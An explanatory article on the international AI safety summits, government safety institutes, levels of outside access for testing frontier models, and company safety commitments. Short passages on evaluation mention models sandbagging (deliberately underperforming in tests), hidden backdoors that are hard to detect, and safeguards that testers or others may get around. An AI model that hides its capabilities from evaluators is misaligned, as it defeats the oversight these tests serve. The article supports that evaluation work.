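# International AI safety summits and outside governments' access to frontier AI models

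## The summits, the institutes and what access to a model means

At the international AI summits, governments and technology companies discuss the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At Bletchley Park, a group of governments and companies agreed that states should help test the most capable AI models, and Britain, the United States and other countries have set up public bodies to do this. Most of the companies that build these models are American, so a government elsewhere that wants to examine one has to ask a foreign company, whose own government may object.

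### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gives much the same definition, describing frontier models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition depends on what other models can do at the time, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does.

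Developers build such a model for many tasks, train it on very large amounts of data, and find out afterwards much of what it can do. The governments gave this as a main reason for concern, writing that the capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They worried that people may misuse a model or that a model may act in ways its developers did not intend, and they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

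Governments want to test models before release because once a model is on sale, customers can use any dangerous ability it has. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), nobody can take it back. Who does the testing also matters, because a company with a launch date and a great deal of money in a model has an interest in a favourable result. In its November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety.

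Ten companies sent leaders to the session on testing at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Eight were based in the United States. The others were Mistral AI, of France, and Google DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010 and owned by Google since 2014. DeepMind's history partly explains the American lead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI policy, describes its purchase by Google and the earlier move of much computing research to the United States after the Second World War. In 2018 a House of Lords committee heard that investment in AI in Britain was small compared with investment in the United States and China. Chinese companies form the other large group of developers. Many at the New Delhi summit hoped to keep the benefits of AI from going to "a handful of American and Chinese companies",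 according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

### Four summits and three kinds of document

| Summit | Date | Host | Endorsing countries | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28, plus the EU | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Leaders: 10, plus the EU. Ministers: 27, plus the EU | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
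| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58 at first, later 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | 86 at first, later 89, plus two international organisations | New Delhi Declaration |

Published counts of the countries backing each summit's declaration vary, partly because leaders and ministers issued separate texts at Seoul and because countries can join after a summit closes. Ten countries joined the Seoul leaders' declaration, which the UK government (2024) published, and 27 joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but joined neither Seoul text. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.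 The AI Action Summit (2025) first listed 58 countries as supporters of the Paris statement, not including the United States or Britain. Three days after the meeting, TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) put the figure at 61. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations for the New Delhi declaration. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reported three more countries by 24 February.

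None of these texts is a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement between states (or international organisations) under international law, and according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the parties must intend it to create legal rights and duties. A text's title does not settle whether it is binding. Britain and China, for example, called their binding 1984 treaty on Hong Kong a Joint Declaration. But states more often choose the word "declaration" to announce aspirations without taking on obligations, as they did at the summits. In the text adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, governments described one initiative after another as voluntary. The EU's member states approved the Paris statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A government that ignores such a declaration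 may lose some standing with the others but breaks no law. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream".

A chair's statement carries even less weight. The host writes it to sum up what the participants discussed or agreed, and they do not sign it. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Britain published its summaries of the Bletchley Park roundtables "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document", so they did not set out even Britain's own policy. Later arguments about access go back to the Bletchley Park agreement on testing, which was also a chair's statement.

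The third kind of document is a company's voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty if broken. At Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy. Companies cannot conclude treaties, and these companies called their commitments voluntary in the text. They also defined "home government", a term that matters for all questions of access, as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Any other government is an outside government to that company. Britain is therefore an outside government to Google, even though Google DeepMind has its head office in London.

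No permanent organisation follows up on any of this. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues observed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each host still set the agenda and the secretariat was still ad hoc.

### Safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two during the Bletchley Park summit, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted them among the summit's major tangible results. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce that had spent four months building a team able to evaluate frontier models. Ministers told the institute to test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025,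 and the American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain created it while refraining from regulating the development of frontier models. Its testers depend on what companies agree to show them.

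### What access consists of

"Access" can mean an account through which testers send questions to a model, or the ability to inspect and change the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to classify these kinds of access. It distinguishes how much of the model external evaluators can reach, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

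Their main worry is a false negative, where the tests miss a dangerous capability that the model has. If evaluators get a model to produce a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they have shown only that their methods did not work in the time they had. How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on the access the evaluators had.

With black-box access, evaluators can ask the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with the written reasoning that precedes them. A company may also supply a "helpful-only" version, without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and may let evaluators switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. Even then, evaluators can try only a small sample of the possible questions, and the results depend heavily on how skilfully they ask.

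Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one. Suppose it would produce a particular dangerous answer, word for word, once in 10,000 attempts. With black-box access, evaluators would have to ask about 10,000 times to expect to see that answer once. If they can read the probabilities, they can calculate the rate directly by multiplying the probabilities of each token in the answer. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the evaluators choose. A model trained to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil it, and fine-tuning can bring out that ability, so evaluators can estimate more reliably the most the model could do.

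White-box access lets evaluators see and alter every part of a model, including its activations (its internal states as it processes a question), its gradients (the signals that steer its training) and its safety filters. They can intervene mid-computation or look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Charnock and colleagues judge that this access gives the most accurate evaluations but also the greatest risk of leaks. Even token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and fuller access might allow someone to reconstruct parts of the weights. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work on it on site or through a controlled interface.

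Information covers the training data, how the company has set up the model, the company's own test results and its safeguards. An evaluator who can't see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may not know whether a refusal means the model lacks the ability or has been instructed to refuse.

In practice, access falls furthest short on time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, yet AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, because reading a model's output probabilities takes fewer samples than counting its answers. But a backdoor, meaning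 hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find from outside, however much the company discloses about its data.

The authors combine the three dimensions into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions and the option of turning filters off | Minimal: system prompt, broad outline of training data, safeguards in use | At least 20 business days |
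| AL2 | Adds grey-box access: fine-tuning, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Substantial: adds how the company ran its own tests and configured the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds white-box access | Comprehensive: adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, evaluators can establish that a model has an obvious dangerous capability or that its safeguards have an obvious flaw, but they cannot say with much confidence that either is absent. Charnock and colleagues think this may be enough for a minor update to an existing model. AL2 lets evaluators estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities more firmly and test its safeguards with a proper attack, but they still cannot alter its internal states or check the company's reported results against the full records. AL2 suits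 a release that brings a large jump in capability, and Charnock and colleagues consider it "clearly within reach" for companies now. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI some of what it requires, including details of how their safeguards work.

AL3 offers the best chance of catching a model that hides its capabilities and of verifying the company's own claims. In January 2026 it was still largely a proposal. Researchers had shown the value of white-box methods on models with published weights, but no external evaluator had tried them on a closed model. The levels are based on public information, so companies may give more access than the levels reflect. According to the published record, though, the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of even AL1 because evaluators had too little time. Even the most generous access would not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security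 Institute regards an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

### Before release and after

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. An outside government can do this only if the company gives it access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Once the model is on sale, officials can buy a subscription like anyone else and test it for as long as the company sells it.

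In that case, officials examine the finished product, with its filters and refusals in place. These can hide what the underlying model can do, so officials may conclude that it lacks an ability when a safeguard is only blocking it, and someone else may later get around that safeguard. Limits on the number of queries may also leave them with too few results for sound statistics. Above all, they learn of a danger only after the public has the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that early testing has a weakness too. Developers often keep changing a model until launch, so the version evaluators saw may differ from the one customers get.

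Models with published weights are an exception, because anyone who downloads one has white-box access without asking the developer. The AI Security Institute tested two from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found them about as capable as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government without access to a new American model can therefore study one roughly as capable as those from a few months before, at least on cyber tasks, but it learns much less about the abilities that are new.

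## Bletchley Park 2023: the promise to let governments test models

### "Early or priority access"

Britain first secured a promise of access to frontier models about six months before the summit. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), all three agreed to let a new government taskforce test their latest models for dangers before release. No other country had reached such an agreement with these companies.

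Sunak's public announcement was looser. In *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) said the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. "Early" suggests access before release, but "priority" could mean only being served ahead of other users, and the wording allowed either. He named no models, gave no dates and did not explain what testers would be able to do.

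TIME reported that officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but left out the technical details, leaving a small team in Downing Street to work out what it meant. They asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and handing them to one government would make it harder to refuse others, democratic or not. Officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run their tests through a chat interface, and admitted privately that asking had been a mistake. They concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them.

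If the tests ran on a company's own servers, its staff could watch them and might adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. Under a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would enter no classified information. For example, they would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

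A week before the summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". But on 8 November Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that officials were still negotiating written access agreements with the three companies (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). According to his testimony, Britain wanted testers to get each model in the form the public would get it: through a chatbot if the company planned to sell a chatbot, with fine-tuning if customers could fine-tune it, and with the weights if the company planned to publish them. For most of the leading models this meant black-box access, perhaps with some fine-tuning.

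### The declaration, and a separate meeting without China

On the first day of the summit, 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of immediate and longer-term risks, said the developers of powerful systems were responsible for making them safe, and promised to work together to identify and reduce the dangers (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*). All the countries present also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

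Clifford considered the declaration an achievement mainly because of who had joined it. Governments had disagreed beforehand even about what frontier AI was, and the text had to stay fairly general to bring in both the United States and China. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that three questions remained contentious: whether developers should publish their models' weights, how many kinds of harm "safety" should cover, and what place to give countries that use AI but do not build it.

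China had no part in the agreement on testing. On 2 November the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, including China. Sunak chaired a separate meeting that day for a smaller group of governments and the companies, which produced the testing statement. Some MPs had understood from press reports that China had declined to sign. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Britain had always planned Sunak's meeting for "like-minded" countries only. He explained that the tests would be intrusive and touch on national security, where Britain and China do not cooperate. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China, and Western ones had none inside it.

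The point about customers is weaker now because the AI Security Institute has since tested Chinese models with published weights, which anyone can download. The point about security cooperation did not depend on the market, and it also explains why the group was so small.

### The wording of the testing statement

In the statement, the UK government listed Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the EU. It also listed ten companies, although Clifford spoke of nine, probably because he counted Google and Google DeepMind as one. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Britain added Elon Musk's xAI, and it added Mistral AI because that company publishes its models' weights.

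These governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. The rest of the statement divides up the work as follows:

| Party | Role in the statement |
|---|---|
| Developers | Devise and carry out safety tests, be transparent, and find technical means of reducing risks |
| Governments, for models developed in their own countries | See that external evaluations take place under local law, working with other suitable governments "as appropriate" |
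| Governments of countries where a model is in use | Keep their existing responsibilities and powers to protect their citizens |
| All the governments listed | Plan to invest in public testing, share results where this is safe, and work towards common methods and standards |
| Britain | Have its new institute ready to assess the next generation of models, including those due in 2024, and help other countries build their own capacity |

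The statement does not contain the word "access". The participants agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment, but no company promised to hand a model to a government, to delay a launch until the tests were finished, or to act on the results.

The words "within their countries" matter most for an outside government. The statement opens by pairing governments with "actors developing AI within their countries", and later makes governments responsible for external evaluations of models developed there. On this reading, the United States is responsible for the testing of models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta develop on its territory, and France is responsible for the testing of Mistral's. Britain is one of the governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" that the United States may choose to work with. A company can still make its own arrangement with Britain,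 but the statement does not require it to.

The Bletchley statement goes by where a model is developed, while the later Seoul definition goes by where the company has its headquarters. Under the Bletchley wording, Britain could therefore claim a role in testing any model that Google DeepMind develops in London.

Under the statement, countries where a model is used but not developed keep their responsibilities to protect citizens against serious risks, so a company could not cite the statement to argue that only the American government may act against an American model. But this provision adds no new powers, and Britain had no law that would let it demand a model before release.

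A footnote to "within their countries" explains that "governments" and "countries" include international organisations acting within their legislative or executive powers. It is clearly meant to cover the European Union, which took part but is not a country. The footnote means the EU can count as the government responsible for a model developed in France or Germany, and can act through its own laws. The mention of legislative powers mattered because the EU was still negotiating its AI Act at the time.

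### What ministers told the public

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the result as a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to jointly test new models for safety before release. His description is close to the statement, but it presents a recognition that collaboration is important as a decision to collaborate. It also leaves out the link between each government and the developers in its own country.

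Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which the statement does not mention. The companies may well have told him this in private, but the government published no text of such an agreement. Perrigo noted the same day that Sunak had not explained how the new deal differed from the June promise, or whether governments would receive the models' weights or only be able to query the models. According to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding. DatacenterDynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world says Sunak* reported that Sunak defended a voluntary arrangement to reporters by saying that "legislation takes time" and that a government needs to know exactly what it is legislating for.

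The strongest published version of the promise is in the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), released on the same day as the testing statement. British officials wrote that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. They also welcomed companies' "commitments" to work with the new institute so that it could test frontier models before deployment. The summary was Britain's account of what the companies had said, and the companies did not sign it.

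*World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the UK Government's press release at the close of the summit, quotes two chief executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. Neither mentioned letting it test a model before release. In the same press release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

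Sunak also spoke of monitoring models during training, according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. The testing statement did not include such monitoring either. The Chair's Summary lists testing early in training among the more ambitious ideas that participants put off to later summits.

On 9 November the government told the House of Commons that it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment" and called this a game changer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Clifford had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the day before that "all nine of the companies signed up". When an MP asked whether developers had agreed to provide full access, he referred her to the statement and said that in it they had agreed to provide enough access to test for extreme national-security risks. The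 statement contains no such sentence. He was franker about its force, telling the committee that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Clifford said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious rival. He expected much greater commercial pressure to release GPT-4's successor early, since every month of testing would delay sales.

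Ministers nevertheless used the agreement as a reason not to legislate yet. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the next models would arrive within six months, while passing a law took about a year. She cited the "landmark agreement" and the new institute as evidence that Britain could act sooner without a law.

### The dispute of spring 2024

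In April 2024 the news site Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let Britain test their models before release. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had given the institute such access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, in March. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter told Politico that neither had let the institute test them.

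Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how it might be done. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute. The newsletter reported that Meta refused to comply with any rules but American ones, which goes further than Clegg's words. Others at the companies worried about intellectual property leaks and delayed releases.

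Clegg's argument fits the testing statement better than it fits Sunak's speech. If each government makes sure that models developed on its own territory are tested, an American company can reasonably deal with the American institute first and leave the two governments to share results. This arrangement was weak because the American institute had little access of its own. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements for pre-release access, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TIME.

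In an online discussion of the article, one commenter wrote that people at the British institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it very wrong. The commenter said that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, and that those involved could not say more because unreleased models were secret. This is possible, since a test under way in April 2024 would have stayed confidential. But the denial is anonymous and second-hand, and in Anthropic's case it is hard to reconcile with Clark's on-the-record remark that the company was still working out how to do such testing.

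Information published since then mostly supports Politico. Three people told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, which matches DeepMind's account. TIME named two other models that were tested before release, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but both came out after Politico's article. TIME wrote of "at least" three such tests, so there may have been earlier ones that nobody has disclosed.

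In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the reports concerned them. "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. They asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, they also wanted it to name any developer that had refused, and they treated a refusal as a breach of the summit agreement. Six months earlier, Clifford had told the same committee that the companies were free to withdraw.

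The government replied in January 2025, after an election had brought a different party to power. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, it said that the institute was working with several developers but that many details were too commercially sensitive to publish. The reply did not establish whether any company had refused access.

### Whether the companies broke a promise

The Center for AI Safety concluded from the Politico story that AI companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, and called for legal requirements instead. Readers of its newsletter replied that they could find no good source for the commitment, and one suspected that it was only the testing statement. The newsletter's writer answered that some verbal agreement was very likely, because the companies had not denied it when Politico asked them, but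 accepted that the companies had broken no specific written commitment. The writer then revised the article to describe the evidence more clearly.

The companies' silence is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a company negotiating access with British officials had good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public, even if he had overstated what it had agreed to. But a company that let such a claim stand for months also let the public and Parliament rely on it.

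The June promise is a better basis for criticism than the testing statement. Sunak attributed it to three named companies, and TIME reported that officials had negotiated the wording with them, so he probably did not invent it. Meta was not one of the three. If Meta promised anything, it did so at Bletchley Park, and the only published evidence of a promise there comes from the British government.

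The clearest test is Claude 3, a major new model that Anthropic released after joining in both the June promise and the November meeting. According to Politico, the institute had not tested it before release. This fell short of what British officials had described in the Chair's Summary, but it did not breach the testing statement. Whether it breached the June promise depends on what "priority" meant and what other access Anthropic was giving at the time. The access agreements Clifford mentioned might settle the question, but they are not public. On the available evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI failed to meet an expectation they had helped create, but nobody has shown that they broke a definite commitment.

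### What the statement required

The testing statement was not legally binding, and its political commitments fell more on governments than on companies. The governments said they planned to build up public testing and share results, and Britain set itself a deadline for having its institute ready. Journalists and parliaments could check whether this happened. A company that tested its own models and was reasonably open about how it did so would have met the statement's terms even if it gave the British institute nothing.

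The participants also did not say what should happen if a government found something dangerous, and nothing in the statement allows a government to delay or stop a release. Some at the summit had proposed requiring developers to prove certain models safe before deploying them, and several wanted to give the existing voluntary commitments a legal footing. The UK Government recorded both proposals for discussion at later meetings. Two years later, the British institute still depended on developers' goodwill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan described its testing before and after release as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers (Narayan, 2025).

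The participants also did not say what would happen if a company's home government objected to the company showing its model to another country. They agreed that governments would cooperate on evaluations "as appropriate" and share results where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A government could therefore keep a model from foreign testers on national-security grounds without breaking either commitment.

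## Seoul 2024: the companies' safety commitments and who kept them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies themselves signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whereas at Bletchley Park the British government had written down what it understood them to have agreed. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, which outsiders could check. The framework would set out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. Separately, governments took a first step towards a network of safety institutes in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

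### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Sunak said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that so many leading companies from different regions had never before accepted the same safety commitments.

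Nvidia and Magic joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, as did two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, had still not signed by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, and outside experts grade nine companies for its index.

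The signatories made eight commitments:

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to stay below the thresholds |
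| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, including, in the extreme, not developing or deploying it |
| V | Keep improving their ability to do all of this |
| VI | Assign the staff, responsibilities and resources needed to keep the commitments |
| VII | Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, with some exceptions, and tell trusted actors more |
| VIII | Explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks |

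A threshold usually describes something a model can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) gives examples from company policies. Anthropic set thresholds for models that can help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for models that can do AI research autonomously. OpenAI set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The company tests a model against each threshold. If the model reaches one, the company applies its planned safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

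Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold, so before releasing it, Anthropic tightened the security around the weights and made the model's refusals harder to get around.

The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is enough. But each company decides when that point has come, because it sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate", and judges its own safeguards. Zhang and colleagues cite the researcher Holden Karnofsky, who argued that the advantage of such "if-then" promises is that people can support them without agreeing on whether a catastrophe is near. That may help explain why companies with very different views of the danger signed the same text.

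### What the companies said about outside evaluators and governments

Under the first commitment, companies should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". In AGORA's copy, the examples of outside evaluators are "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The commitment gives nobody a right of access, and a company that invites no outside evaluators has no outside results to consider.

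Under this wording, Britain's AISI could test an American model if either the company invited it as an independent evaluator or the United States named it as an appropriate body. Neither this text nor the Bletchley testing statement covers the case where the American government objects.

Elsewhere in the document, the companies committed more firmly to "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harm as an attacker would. The companies did not say who the external testers should be or whether the testing should finish before release.

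The companies also agreed to tell governments more than the public. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still, where appropriate, give the fuller details in confidence to "trusted actors", such as a company's home government or a body which that government has appointed. An outside government could count as a trusted actor, but the commitment specifically mentions only home governments and their appointed bodies.

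Some companies wrote a similar preference into their own policies. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that needed more than its basic level of security. Google DeepMind promised to inform "appropriate government authorities", which could include Britain's, when a model reached a critical level of capability. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

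### How many companies published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog organisation, published the first widely used assessment nine days after the deadline. It reported that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, breaks down the Midas Project tracker's results into six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied partly and six that had fallen short.

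The Midas Project found vague and incomplete thresholds at every company, even those that had fully complied, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Its grades depend partly on whether a company published a framework, which is a matter of fact, and partly on one small organisation's view of the framework's quality, with which people could reasonably disagree.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a safety policy in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the commitments at Seoul or joined later, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without a policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and worked with Anthropic on the first such policy, checked only whether each company had one.

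METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of those eight as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are borderline. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If both count as failures, six of the original 16 companies had no proper framework. The Midas Project's tracker also shows six companies falling short, so they are probably the same ones.

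Zhang and colleagues also counted eight of 20, and noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. However, Chinese rules require providers of public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment before release, although regulators mainly look at content and information security. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards.

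METR's count, which found that twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, is the most recent full count cited here. The Future of Life Institute has newer evidence, up to 3 June 2026, but it covers only seven signatories. It confirms that two of the eight companies without a published framework in METR's count, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none six months later.

Mistral's absence is the hardest to excuse, since the institute calls it the top European AI company. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. It argued that customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models can be independently scrutinised. These are reasons to release weights, but they do not explain why Mistral has not produced the framework it agreed to,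 since it was already publishing weights when it made that commitment.

Every signatory undertook to publish a framework. A company that has fallen behind could also say in its defence that it has no frontier model to assess, since the commitments apply only to such models, defined much as they were at Bletchley Park. But it could have published a short framework saying so.

### A comparison with the White House commitments

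In the Seoul text, the companies also reaffirmed a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming, sharing information and protecting model weights. The list covers the same eight subjects, in the same order, as the voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Ten of the 20 Seoul signatories had also made the White House commitments, so their record on those partly indicates how seriously they took this part of the Seoul text.

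*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies that had made these commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, a promise about research on risks to society became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

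For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. The company scored 1 if these documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not. News reports and leaks did not count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

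The main weakness of this method is that a company may score zero because it did nothing or only because it published nothing. This matters most for the security of model weights, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the 11 companies with no points also build few models of their own and have less to protect. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that companies leave their weights unguarded, though it shows that the public cannot tell how well the weights are protected.

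Scores can also be too high, because a company can earn a point for its own unverified account of what it does. The method cannot show whether the commitments changed a company's behaviour.

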